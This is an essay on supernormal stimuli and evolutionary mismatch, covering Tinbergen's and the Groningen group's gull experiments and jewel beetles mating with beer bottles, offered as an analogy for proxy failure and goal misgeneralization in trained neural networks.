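# Supernormal Stimuli and Evolutionary Mismatch as Models of Proxy Failure in Trained Networks

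## What it means for an evolved preference to come apart from fitness

A supernormal stimulus is an object, usually artificial, that triggers an animal's response more strongly than the natural object for which the response evolved. It belongs to a wider class of cases in which an evolved response stops benefiting the animal. In a simple case from the psychologist Deirdre Barrett's *Supernormal Stimuli*, a male Siamese fighting fish beats himself against a mirror placed at the side of his aquarium, attacking his reflection as if it were an intruder.

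For the fish's ancestors, a brightly coloured male shape at close range was nearly always a rival, and driving rivals off presumably increased fitness. Fitness is an organism's reproductive success, including its effect on relatives' reproduction, and it is the criterion by which natural selection sorts variants. The fish, however, responds to a shape and a colour rather than to fitness itself. The shape and colour are a proxy, which is a cue or inner target that a selected or trained system responds to and that tracked the selection criterion in the environment where selection took place. Proxy decoupling occurs when the environment changes and the proxy stops tracking the criterion.

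Artificial neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from automatic adjustment on many examples, raise the same problem. Training scores a network's results and produces a network that responds to whatever features of its inputs went along with a good score. The inputs it receives in use may differ from those in training, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. One possible consequence is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training signal was correct.

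### Why selection leaves behind responses to cues

Most biologists start from the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr drew in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). He asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire set off south on the night of 25 August, and gave four correct answers. The bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it migrate in response to certain stimuli, whereas the screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution and stays. The days had shortened enough to make the bird ready to migrate. A cold air mass with northerly winds passed over on the 25th. Mayr called the day length and the cold front, acting on the bird's physiology, the proximate causes of the migration. He called the lack of winter food and the inherited constitution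 its ultimate causes, which have many thousands of generations of selection behind them.

In Mayr's account, warblers evolved to migrate because they would starve if they stayed for the winter, but an individual warbler leaves when the days shorten to a certain length and the weather turns. Day length is a reliable proxy for the coming food shortage because winter has followed the shortening days for as long as warblers have existed, and the days shorten before the insects run out. If New Hampshire winters became mild enough to keep a warbler fed, a bird that responded to these cues would still go south.

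Mayr also quotes the physiologist Jacques Loeb on tadpoles, in which an experiment can separate the two kinds of cause. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. But even the youngest tadpole, which cannot live on land, grows legs when fed thyroid gland. The adaptive explanation is still true of frogs in general, though the trigger works even where that explanation does not apply.

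Niko Tinbergen, the Dutch student of animal behaviour who coined the term "supernormal stimulus", made a finer division in 1963. He asked what causes a behaviour at the moment, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival and how it evolved. The first two questions are proximate in Mayr's terms, and the last two are ultimate. Tinbergen wanted biologists to keep the four questions distinct and give each equal attention, as Taborsky (2014) recalls in a critical review of the paper's influence. The advice is useful here because an answer to one question is easily mistaken for an answer to another. Round objects in a nest used to be eggs, which explains why a bird should care about roundness. But this does not identify the sign stimulus, the small part of the situation that triggers the innate response. Nor does it settle how the bird will treat an object rounder than any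 egg, which Tinbergen had to find out by experimenting with egg dummies.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argue in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that an organism is an "adaptation-executer" and not a "fitness-maximizer". Random changes arise in the inherited design of organisms, and designs that cause more copies of themselves, through the organism's own offspring or through its kin, become more common. Over many generations this process builds mechanisms that produce behaviour in response to the present environment. Selection plays no further part when the organism acts. To explain why Susan salts her eggs, they would therefore ask what salt preference humans evolved, if any, and how it suited the body's need for salt and the chances of finding some in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages in which most human evolution took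 place, rather than how salting her eggs increases her fitness.

On this view, an animal's goals are proximate ones, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that a goal like "have as many offspring as possible" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. That seems too strong, since a person can form exactly that intention. The argument requires only that selection did not give animals both such a goal and a way to check progress towards it. It did not do so because the effect of a meal or a fight on an animal's number of grandchildren comes far too late for the animal to learn from it.

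An animal can be described as executing its adaptations or as maximizing its fitness. The two descriptions predict much the same behaviour in the environment that shaped the animal, but different behaviour when that environment changes. *Adaptation executors*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to reasoning and AI, illustrates this with taste buds. If human taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might be expected to start finding lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Instead, taste buds still execute a preference from a time when calories were scarce. One could object that the distinction is only verbal, because a chess computer maximizes its evaluation of the position by executing instructions. But that evaluation is itself a stand-in for winning, so the example better supports the distinction.

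A more serious disagreement came from biologists who explained behaviour by its present effect on fitness. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) is a reply to them. One of them, Austin Hughes, thought it was poor method to appeal to past advantages when a widespread behaviour affects fitness now. Robin Dunbar suggested that a single deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible, could produce all the different social systems within a species as circumstances varied. If Dunbar were right in general, lasting proxy failure would be rare, because animals would adjust their behaviour to whatever now served reproduction.

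Tooby and Cosmides reply that an organism's genetic endowment does not change after conception and that selection has no foresight, so present conditions cannot have shaped present adaptations. When behaviour does suit present conditions, they explain the fit by the present still resembling the past in the ways that matter to the mechanism. The logic is hard to fault, but Paul Turke and others raised the practical worry that nobody can observe the ancestral past, and it is easy to make up a story about what some cue used to indicate. Tooby and Cosmides answer that the present world is full of evidence about the past. They have a point, but the animal cases are still much firmer than most of the human ones, because an experimenter can alter the cue and watch what the animal does.

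### Mismatch, and two ways for a proxy to fail

A little notation shows why selection leaves this weakness in place. Let x be a situation, p(x) how often ancestors met it, c(x) the cue that the animal perceives in it, and b(x) the gain or loss in fitness from responding in it. A response rule r assigns a strength of response to each value of the cue. If the gain or loss grows in proportion to the response (a simplification), the rule's average return is

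W(r) = Σ p(x) · r(c(x)) · b(x), with the sum running over all situations x.

Selection favours rules with a high W, and a rule has a high W whenever c and b went together often enough under p, for whatever reason. A situation that no ancestor met has p(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Two rules that agree about every situation the ancestors met therefore have the same W, however much they disagree about other situations, and selection cannot favour one over the other.

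Tooby and Cosmides make a similar point in words with their "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". They describe it as a statistical composite of the ancestral conditions relevant to one adaptation, weighted by how often those conditions occurred and how much they affected fitness. They insist that it is not a place or a period. Because it is specific to each adaptation, the environment for the human eye is somewhat different from the one for the language faculty.

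Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that was adaptive in past environments does harm in a changed one. Rolling into a ball protects a hedgehog from a fox but not from a car. Ecologists call this an evolutionary trap when rapid change leads animals to follow formerly reliable cues and choose an option that lowers their fitness. Mismatch is harmful by definition, whereas distribution shift is only a difference in inputs and may not harm a network.

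Tooby and Cosmides describe the change as an environmental "mutation", in which a regularity that a mechanism depended on no longer holds. Their main example is incest avoidance. Humans seem to have a mechanism that dampens sexual interest between people who lived in close contact during their first several years. Among hunter-gatherers, children who grew up that closely were commonly kin, so the cue was reliable. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from the earliest ages, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. The mechanism was working as it always had, but it led them to avoid suitable partners.

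The kibbutz is an example of a detached cue, the form of decoupling in which the cue occurs without the thing it used to indicate. A pacifier is another. It feels like a nipple in the baby's mouth, so the baby sucks, but no milk comes. In the notation above, c has a value that ancestors often encountered, but the b that comes with it has changed.

The other form is the exaggerated cue, which is stronger than any natural instance and draws a stronger response than the natural object does. Barrett's examples include the huge-eyed stuffed animal. Large eyes in a small face are typical of infants, and a toymaker can make them larger than any infant's. Here c itself lies outside the range our ancestors encountered. The toy is also a detached cue, since there is no infant, and the two forms often occur together. Few parents would prefer the toy to the baby, so the effect, if there is one, is limited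 to the pull of the face. Testing for it would require comparing faces that differ only in eye size.

Explaining the response to an exaggerated cue thus takes more than explaining the response to a detached one. Selection does not act on what a rule does beyond the cue's natural range, so the response there could rise, level off or collapse. Which happens depends on how the animal's nervous system turns the cue into a response, and knowing the selection pressure is not enough to predict it. Mayr thought that natural selection could explain a great deal but reliably predict very little, and he pointed out that separate breeding lines under the same selection pressure respond at different rates and with different side effects.

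Barrett's 2010 book extends Tinbergen's idea from birds and fish to people. Animals, she writes, meet supernormal stimuli mostly when experimenters build them, whereas humans make their own, from sugary drinks and French fries to diatribes about menacing enemies. She argues that human instincts for food, sex and defending territory developed for life on the savannah, and that modern versions of their triggers now help to drive obesity, compulsive television watching and even the wars of the past century. Her remedy is self-control, which a large brain makes possible once people recognize the trigger. The breadth of her account is a weakness, because although one can identify the cue for food and test a stronger version against a weaker one, it is far less clear what the natural object would be for a war or how to measure the response to it.

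### Six questions to put to a case

Cases this different are only comparable if one asks the same things of each.

1. What is the proxy? The answer has to be something that can vary on its own. Barrett reports that female chickadees favour males with high crests, and that when researchers put little pointed caps on runts, females preferred them to fitter males without hats. Crest height is a proxy in the required sense, and "a good mate" is not.

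2. What did the proxy track? For the chickadees there is a definite claim, that the largest and healthiest males have the highest crests. For many human cases there is only a plausible guess about the Pleistocene.

3. What changed? Either the cue now occurs without its object, or it has become stronger than any natural instance, or both. A cap on a runt detaches the crest from the health behind it, and the cap counts as exaggerated only if it stands taller than any real crest.

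4. Did the response exceed the response to the natural object? Many cases fail here without being any less real. Nobody claims that kibbutz children avoided one another more than siblings do.

5. Did anyone measure a cost? Tooby and Cosmides call the kibbutz avoidance only potentially maladaptive, and they say that its effect on fitness is irrelevant to explaining it. That may be so, but without a measured cost one has shown a misdirected response and not yet a mismatch. Intuition is a poor guide. A hen whose eggs the farmer takes every morning may lay 3,000 in a lifetime, as Barrett notes, without hatching a chick, which looks like total failure until one remembers that farmers breed from good layers.

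6. Could learning or further selection correct the error? Learning helps only if the animal gets some sign that it has gone wrong, and learning can run on a proxy of its own: a newly hatched goose, in Mayr's example, accepts as its parent the first moving object that it can follow. Selection can be quick by its own standards. Tooby and Cosmides mention peoples with a history of herding, many of whom can digest milk as adults. But it works only through differences in reproduction over generations, so it does nothing for the individual that has already made the mistake. A network whose developers have stopped training it is in much the same position, and its errors stay until somebody trains it again.

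## Gulls, oversized eggs and painted bills

Tinbergen came to supernormal stimuli while trying to find out which parts of a situation an animal responds to. He did much of this work on the three-spined stickleback, a small fish. In spring, the male takes a territory, turns red on the throat and belly, and drives other males away. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes two sets of model fish, one with red undersides and one in the silver and greenish black of a male outside the breeding season. Tinbergen and his colleagues placed the models in more than 20 occupied territories, in irregular order and with pauses between tests. Males attacked the red-bellied models much more fiercely, even crude ones that only vaguely resembled fish, and reacted little to accurate models without red.

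The red underside is a sign stimulus, and in Tinbergen's account the animal may perceive the rest of the situation without reacting to it. A male that had grown up alone and had never seen another stickleback reacted to the same features of the models as other males did, so it cannot have learned them from rivals. Tinbergen supposed that each unlearned reaction has its own device in the central nervous system, the innate releasing mechanism, which triggers the reaction when the right sign stimuli arrive. He inferred this device from behaviour and knew nothing about its wiring.

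Each reaction has its own mechanism, even when several reactions are directed at the same object. A female stickleback follows a red fish to the nest, but once she is inside, the male makes her lay by repeatedly thrusting his snout against her body. When Tinbergen's group took the male away and did the thrusting with a glass rod, she laid just as well. Male grayling butterflies chase paper butterflies of every colour, so Tinbergen long thought them colour-blind, until he saw that the same males strongly prefer yellow and blue when they look for flowers. So a proxy that governs one response may have no influence on another, and an animal that ignores a cue in one test may still be able to perceive it.

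Some sign stimuli depend on position or proportion, so an experimenter cannot always strengthen them by increasing a single quantity. A model stickleback with a red back provokes far less fighting than one with a red belly, so the cue is red in a certain place. Nestling thrushes stretch their open mouths towards a parent's head, and Tinbergen and a colleague tested them with two-headed cardboard parents. The nestlings aimed at a 1-centimetre head rather than a 3-centimetre one when the body was 4 centimetres across, but at the larger head when the same two heads were on an 8-centimetre body. They were responding to the size of the head relative to the body, so simply enlarging the head would not have improved the dummy.

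### How cues add up

Most reactions depend on several sign stimuli at once. When male graylings pursue passing females, for example, they respond to shade, movement and distance. A dark paper model drew more pursuits than a white one, a fluttering model more than a gliding one, and a near model more than a distant one. A white, gliding model drew few pursuits, and painting it dark or making it flutter improved it equally well. A. Seitz had found much the same in a cichlid fish, whose response depended on how many sign stimuli the dummy had and hardly at all on which ones. Tinbergen translated Seitz's German term as the rule of heterogeneous summation, which holds that the strength of a response depends on the summed effects of the different stimuli acting at the same time.

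Tinbergen pictured a reservoir into which all the stimuli pour, with only the level mattering to the response. In symbols, let i be the animal's internal readiness, let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the contributions of three sign stimuli, and let th be the threshold. The response occurs when

i + e₁ + e₂ + e₃ ≥ th,

and above the threshold it grows stronger with the total.

Tinbergen used the rule to answer two claims that a cue had no effect. The ornithologist A. L. Rand had watched song sparrows clear droppings from the nest even when the nestlings had not displayed the ring of feathers around the vent that was thought to prompt this, and he concluded that the ring did nothing. M. Leiner had made the same kind of inference about the male stickleback's red belly, because females would follow a male in red light, which hides the color. Tinbergen replied that the remaining stimuli could have been enough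 to pass the threshold. He had once observed a herring gull that lived for several years on one leg, and he remarked that nobody would conclude from this that gulls have a leg too many. To detect a cue's effect, an experimenter has to compare two models that differ only in that cue, preferably under conditions so poor that the cue decides whether the animal responds at all. An animal in a state of high readiness is useless for this test because it accepts nearly anything, as when one captive robin mated with a dead companion.

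This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule could let a dummy score higher than an egg. Suppose a gull finds an object beside its nest and rolls it in if the total reaches 9.

| Object | Shape | Size | Ground colour | Speckles | Internal readiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real egg | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Large green dummy, densely speckled | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
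| Large brown dummy, no speckles | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Normal-sized red dummy, no speckles | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The large speckled dummy scores four points higher than the real egg. The plain brown dummy ties with the real egg because its size makes up for the missing speckles. The red dummy falls one point short of the score needed for the gull to roll it in, though a gull with an internal readiness of 3 would roll it in as well.

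Adding the contributions together does not by itself make a stimulus supernormal. If every contribution peaked at the value found in real eggs, the real egg would have the highest possible total, and a dummy could at best tie with it. The dummy wins only because at least one contribution keeps growing past the natural value, or peaks at a value that real eggs seldom have. The summation rule does not determine whether that happens, so researchers had to test it by offering birds eggs that no bird lays.

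### Spotted eggs, extra eggs and a giant egg

In the 1930s, Otto Koehler and A. Zagarus found that ringed plovers, small shorebirds that nest on open ground, preferred white eggs with black spots to their own, which are light brown with darker brown spots. Tinbergen describes the experiment in *The Study of Instinct* (1951), in a passage on supernormal sign stimuli that begins on page 44. The birds were probably responding to the contrast between spots and background, which is sharper in black on white than on any egg a plover lays. A white egg on a beach would presumably be easy for a predator to find, so the colour of plover eggs need not have evolved to match the birds' preference.

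In that passage Tinbergen describes oystercatchers, black and white waders that usually lay about three eggs. They preferred a clutch of five. He also offered them single eggs of three sizes: one of their own, one the size of a herring gull's, and one twice as long and twice as wide as a herring gull's. They usually chose the largest. A herring gull's egg is about 7 centimetres long, so the largest egg was roughly 14 centimetres long, about two and a half times the length of the oystercatcher's own.

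The oystercatchers chose among eggs that the experimenter had set out, and most of their choices, but not all, went to the giant one. A popular version of this story exaggerates both the behaviour and the egg, with a bird abandoning its clutch to sit on an egg the size of a volleyball. Preferring one egg in a test is much less drastic than deserting a clutch, and a volleyball, at about 21 centimetres across, has roughly seven times the volume of Tinbergen's largest eggs.

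Other retellings change the bird and the scientist. *summary classic ethology*, an online textbook page, says Konrad Lorenz got the response from greylag geese with "a gigantic egg". Tinbergen and Lorenz did publish together on egg-rolling in the greylag goose in 1938, but when Tinbergen cited that paper ten years later, he used it for a weaker claim, that ground-nesting birds will try to incubate rounded objects of very different sizes and colours. Accepting a huge egg shows that a goose tolerates unusual sizes. The egg is supernormal only if the goose prefers it to a real one or responds to it more strongly.

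Even the oystercatcher result calls for caution. In 1948 Tinbergen warned against tests that offer two dummies side by side, because an animal often reacts to whichever one it sees first. Oystercatchers may therefore choose a very large egg partly because they notice it sooner, and the published result does not separate this effect from a preference for size. Dealing with problems of this kind took much longer experiments on another bird.

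### The herring gull's ideal egg

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, studied the question at the University of Groningen with R. H. Drent and a succession of students. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté*, counts twelve breeding seasons of work on herring gulls between 1951 and 1974, in which the gulls chose between pairs of artificial eggs under strict procedures. The University of Groningen's museum page *Baerends' eggs* mentions about two hundred painted dummies, as well as glass, square and giant eggs, which Baerends and his students took to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling.

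The results filled a monograph of more than 400 pages, *The Herring Gull and its Egg, Part II* (1982), which Juan Delius (1984) summarized in a review for *Animal Behaviour*. The experimenters usually measured retrieval, in which a gull uses its bill to roll an egg from outside the nest back in. They ran the comparisons in sequence and chose each test based on earlier ones, a method they likened to playing chess with the gulls. Delius accepted their case that this was better than mass screening, but he thought they had not explained their rules for choosing tests well enough for others to repeat the method easily.

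The gulls were more likely to retrieve larger dummies across the whole range tested, from half the length of a normal egg to twice the length, or eight times the volume. The authors also found a weaker preference for the normal, medium size, which they attributed to fear after watching how the birds behaved around the larger dummies. In the worked example, fear would be another column, with entries that become more negative as size increases. This explanation is plausible, and the observations of frightened gulls keep it from being arbitrary, but it shares a weakness with any explanation that combines two opposing tendencies, since a suitable amount of fear could be made to fit almost any curve.

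Shape mattered less than one might expect. Cylinders and prisms did worse than egg-shaped dummies, but the gulls still retrieved and sat on them. Dummies that were too broad or too long for their size did only slightly worse than well-proportioned ones.

Gulls preferred background colours in the order green, brown, yellow, blue, red. Brown came second, although it is close to the most common background colour of real herring gull eggs. Blue came next to last, although it resembles a rare variety of those eggs. The least preferred colours also made gulls break off incubating. Gulls retrieved a dummy egg more readily when its background was lighter and its speckles were darker, smaller and more numerous.

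The Groningen group then varied size, shape, colour and speckling together. The results suggested that each feature adds its own share to a dummy's value, much as Tinbergen's summation rule held. By combining features, the group made a dummy that was clearly supernormal compared with real eggs. It was half as large again as a real egg, with normal proportions and dense dark speckles on a green ground. Plain imitations of a normal egg did somewhat worse than the real thing, for reasons that Delius thought the book did not adequately explain. This strengthens the main result, because the supernormal dummy had to make up for whatever the artificial eggs lacked in order to outperform real ones.

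The winning dummy was exaggerated in size, but it is less clear whether its colour also lay outside the natural range. The group described a large sample of real eggs with one set of colour scales and never related the dummies' paints to those scales. The green that gulls preferred may be greener than any real egg, or it may be a shade that some eggs already have.

The colour ranking conflicts with earlier work. In 1937, H. L. Booy and Tinbergen reported that herring gulls incubated blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally readily, and that only red eggs differed. Gulls throw red objects out of the nest. Tinbergen wrote that when he offered a gull an intensely red wooden egg of normal shape and size, the bird repeatedly began to sit, then got up to peck at the egg. If it managed to settle, the touch of the egg outweighed its colour and the bird came to rest.

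Only yellow, blue and red appear in both sets of results, and red ranks lowest in both. The results disagree on whether gulls prefer yellow to blue, which may be due to how the preference was tested. If a gull readily sits on both a yellow egg and a blue one, both are above its threshold, and only a direct comparison or a test close to the threshold would reveal a moderate difference between them. Tinbergen made this argument against Leiner in 1948, and it seems to apply equally to his own finding about egg colour, which he repeats in the same paper.

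According to the Groningen museum's page, gulls respond to shape and size and hardly care about colour or dots. That is close to the 1937 view but hard to reconcile with the 1982 book as Delius describes it. Possibly size had by far the largest effect and the page's writer left out the smaller ones.

Findings from one gull species may not hold for another. Noble and Lehrman (1940), in *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull*, studied a colony of more than 500 laughing gulls in New Jersey in 1938. They put two identical nests side by side, each half on the site of the bird's own nest, with normal eggs in one and coloured eggs in the other. In all twelve tests with red, blue or yellow spots, the birds chose the normal eggs. In six more tests they rejected plaster eggs that closely matched the real ones in colour and pattern, and Noble and Lehrman could not explain why. Red disturbed the birds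 most and blue much less, while the evidence on yellow was unclear.

Noble and Lehrman also tested egg colour against nest site. A laughing gull with normal eggs on its own site ignores a second nest nearby. When they coloured the eggs on the site and put normal ones in a nest up to 32 inches away, only two of eight birds settled on the coloured eggs without first sitting on the others. One bird went back and forth between the nests and settled on its red eggs after two hours. Both the site and the normal colour influenced the birds, but neither was decisive, which is broadly consistent with summation. However, no colour did better than the natural one in these tests, and nobody offered the laughing gulls an oversized egg. Noble and Lehrman added that with wild birds they could not tell how much of the response was innate. A gull that has sat on brown eggs for several seasons could have learned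 what eggs look like.

Herring gulls also learned. After the Groningen group made some of them incubate peculiar dummy eggs, those gulls preferred such dummies in later retrieval tests, unless this conflicted with a strong existing preference. By then the theory had moved on from 1948. The group's monograph rejected both the innate releasing mechanism and simple sensory filters as explanations of its results. It proposed its own model, which Delius called somewhat plain but closer to the truth than its predecessors. The findings about cues and how they add together have therefore held up better than the mechanism Tinbergen proposed to explain them.

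The Groningen researchers recorded which dummy eggs gulls rolled into their nests and sat on, but nobody reported how these preferences affected the number of chicks the gulls raised. Outside an experiment, an egg lying beside a herring gull's nest is very likely the gull's own, so a preference for oversized green eggs would do no harm until something in the gull's environment began to supply them. Delius remarks that herring gulls, unlike some other species, are under no pressure to evolve precise egg recognition, and he finds it surprising that their rather arbitrary preferences are nevertheless so definite.

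### The red patch and the thin red rod

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. The parent then regurgitates food. In the 1930s the ornithologist Friedrich Goethe tested newly hatched chicks with two stuffed heads, one in natural colours and one whose patch he had painted yellow. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two chicks hatched in an incubator also favoured the red patch. Goethe also saw chicks peck at cherries and the soles of red rubber shoes. Tinbergen thought these results settled the value of the patch, but he wanted tests with other colours and patch positions.

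He ran those tests himself, using flat cardboard heads with patches of varying colour and position. In his original figures, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. The claim that they peck most at red nevertheless became one of the best-known findings in the study of animal behaviour.

Carel ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) explain in *Tinbergen revisited* how the discrepancy arose. Tinbergen published the black result in a Dutch natural history magazine in 1948. He later decided that his method had been flawed, because he had shown the chicks the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the figures to compensate. Afterwards he described the experiment as if he had presented all the models equally often, which he had not. In *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* ("Herring Gull News"), an article that followed his 1953 book on the species, he cites the 1948 piece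 for the finding that newborn chicks tend to peck at anything red within reach, without mentioning black at that point.

The evidence survived because Tinbergen left data sheets and cardboard models in Leiden when he moved to Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, recalls on a blog that ten Cate found discrepancies between the sheets and the published accounts, hesitated for some time about what to do, and then used the discrepancies in his lectures. Some of his students suggested repeating the experiment. In a separate essay, ten Cate traced how the accounts became less faithful to the original data with each retelling, and considered whether Tinbergen had been biased by his expectations.

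An example, again with invented numbers, shows how the supposed error would arise. Suppose that a chick pecks the red patch 10 times at first sight and one time fewer at each later showing, and that it pecks the black patch 9 times at first sight. If the experimenter shows red five times and black once, red averages 8 pecks and black 9, even though the chick prefers red when both are new.

Ten Cate's group tested whether something like this had happened, using replicas of the original models. They first repeated the experiment as Tinbergen had actually done it, with the red patch shown more often, and red did not come first. They then showed all the models equally often, as Tinbergen later claimed to have done. Red moved to the top, and the other models kept their order. The chicks' interest in the overused red model fell disproportionately, which confirmed the cause. The results therefore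 support both the preference for red and Tinbergen's guess about his error. However, he spent years reporting a correction as an observation, and it took six decades to show that the correction was sound.

Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns*, found that adding a contrasting spot to a beak made tern chicks peck at it more. Adult Arctic terns have a plain red beak in the breeding season, when they feed chicks, and a black-tipped one in winter. The chicks pecked more at the black-tipped version, even though they would not normally see it on a parent bringing food. The black tip may work through contrast. If contrast also matters to herring gull chicks, it would help explain why a black patch on a yellow bill drew so many pecks in Tinbergen's cardboard tests.

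In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported the most famous of the artificial bills, a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the end and no head behind it. Herring gull chicks pecked at it faster than at a parent's bill. The rod is thinner and much redder than any bill a chick meets in nature, and it has several sharp edges between red and white where a real bill has one patch. Because of the 1950 result, Hailman included an extremely long, thin bill among his own models in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* (1962).

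In a doctoral thesis on lesser black-backed gulls, Ross-Smith (2009) tested which features of the rod made chicks respond. Using chicks from Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, she varied the rod's thickness and the number and width of its stripes, and removed single features. She found little support for Tinbergen and Perdeck's suggestion that the shape was effective because of the angle at which a newly hatched chick, crouching in the nest, first sees its parent's bill. There was some evidence that the response came from the chicks' food preferences, since they chose food items that were red, thin or white-striped like the rod, but she could not rule out that the preference is a by-product of how their nervous system works.

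If the feeding explanation is right, pecking at the rod may be less of a mistake than it looks, because red, thin and striped would be features of things worth eating. The proxy would originally have tracked food as well as a parent, though the rod still gives no food. The experimenters counted pecks but did not follow the chicks, so it is unknown whether a preference for striped rods made them grow more slowly or die sooner. A few minutes of pecking at a rod is very unlikely to have done a chick much harm.

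### What experience changes

Ross-Smith found that inexperienced chicks pecked at a wide range of objects and that their reactions changed quickly with experience. She suggests that this helps them learn what their own parents and surroundings look like and what is good to eat, which matters when a chick competes with its siblings at every meal. On a smaller scale, ten Cate's chicks also changed their behaviour, losing interest in the over-used red model during the experiment.

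The adult gulls that grew fond of the odd eggs they had incubated learned in the opposite direction from the chicks, probably because the two get different feedback. A chick pecks at a bill many times a day, and each time it either gets food or does not. A gull on a wooden egg feels only the ordinary sensations of incubation for about four weeks, after which it may notice that nothing has hatched. Until then, every hour on the nest makes the wooden egg more familiar.

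Even within one animal, experience can correct one response and leave another unchanged. In the cichlid fish that Seitz studied, males reared in isolation would court something as simple as a silvery ball, while males that had grown up among their own kind courted only live females and ignored even the most accurate models. But both groups attacked the same crude dummies, provided that these were flat-sided, glossy and spotted in the right way.

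## Jewel beetles and beer bottles

Experimenters made the gulls' giant eggs, but male jewel beetles in Western Australia courted litter that motorists had thrown from their cars. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983), a two-page note, describes male *Julodimorpha bakewelli* trying to copulate with "stubbies", the squat brown beer bottles then common in the area. In 2011, Gwynne and Rentz won an Ig Nobel Prize, a comic award for real research, for the note. People now tell the story far more confidently than the evidence allows.

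### Four bottles and six males

In *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, Crew places the observations near the town of Dongara in September 1981. The beetle is golden brown and about 4 centimetres long. Males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are larger and cannot fly. According to an NPR story on WGBH's website, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed a male gripping a bottle, then found three more bottles, two of them with a male on each. Crew reports four males at this point, not three.

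In a small experiment, the two biologists then set four stubbies side by side on open ground, where a passing male could see them. Within 30 minutes two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males in all mounted the bottles. None left until the biologists removed him.

Scientific American reports that wine bottles of a different brown drew no beetles. Beer was not the attraction either, since the stubbies were long dry and the males did not gather at the neck. (Crew adds that the beetles ignored stubbies with beer still in them, which is hard to reconcile with Gwynne and Rentz's statement that they used litter from the highway.) Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were attracted by the brown colour of the glass and by the light reflected from a band of small bumps near the base, which resembled the reflection from a female's dimpled wing cases.

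They also watched one male stay on his bottle while ants bit "the soft portions of his everted genitalia." A dead male covered with ants lay about an inch away. In a 2011 Live Science interview, *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalled many more dead beetles, with "bits and pieces of many beetles" around the more attractive bottles.

Gwynne and Rentz called the bottle a "supernormal releaser", in effect a female bigger, browner and shinier than any real one. In 2011 Gwynne suggested an evolutionary reason why males might respond to it: larger females have more eggs, so selection would have favoured males that preferred the largest brown female. This is reasonable, but testing it would require offering males a bottle and a live female at the same time, and the experiment included no females. The responses of the six males show that a bottle is enough to trigger mating, which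 makes it a detached cue, but not that males prefer it to a female, as they would have to for it to be a supernormal stimulus.

The males' refusal to leave the bottles is weak evidence that they prefer bottles to females. A male on a female can finish mating and then presumably leaves. A male on a bottle never finishes, so he might stay for hours even if he would have chosen a female over it.

Bellamy and Weir (2008), in *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879*, repeat a naturalist's report that males flew to females that sat still in foliage and released pheromones, chemicals that attract mates. If males often find females this way, females have a cue that bottles lack. By Tinbergen's rule of summation, that scent could make up for a bottle being much larger and shinier.

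The wine bottles do not show which of the proposed cues mattered, because they differed from the stubbies in both colour and shape and presumably had no bumps. Separating the cues would require a smooth stubby of the right brown and a bumpy one of the wrong colour. Since only two of the four stubbies attracted a beetle in the first half hour, the beetles could also have missed the few wine bottles by chance.

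No one measured an effect on the beetle's numbers either. Gwynne and Rentz wrote only that discarded bottles "could potentially cause great interference with the mating system". In 2011 Gwynne thought that females were probably losing mates. Whether they were depends on how many males the bottles occupied, because one male can mate with several females and the remaining males may have been enough. Scientific American noted that nobody had studied the question. Mitchell (2016), in *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles*, reports the view that the bottles did not threaten the species' survival, because vast areas of bush have no bottles.

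The beetle's species is uncertain. Bellamy and Weir restored *J. saundersii* as a separate species from *J. bakewellii* (their spelling), after catalogues had treated the two as one for more than a century. They left open how many species there are between western Victoria and Western Australia, and they still attributed the bottle habit to *J. bakewellii*. The Australian Biological Resources Study's *Australian Faunal Directory* does the same. Mitchell calls the beetle *saundersi*, and Van Den Berg (2021) says in *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* that the matter is still under debate. The species' identity could matter for conservation, because a species confined to part of that range would have fewer places without roads and litter. The uncertainty does not cast doubt on the behaviour, which other observers have since recorded on social media.

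### The brewery that may have changed its bottle

In the popular version of the story on WGBH's site, Australian beer companies learned that their bottles were reducing the beetle population and replaced the bumps with smooth glass, and the beetles lost all interest.

Rentz and Gwynne were much less sure that their research had changed the bottle. Rentz told Live Science that Gwynne had written to the brewing company and never received an answer. Later bottles lacked the bumps, so the company may have acted on the letter. Gwynne added that a television programme credited their research for a change by the Swan Brewery, "but we haven't been able to verify that". Mitchell calls the brewery's motive a rumour. Nobody has shown why the bottle changed, and nobody had measured a decline in the beetles for the change to reverse.

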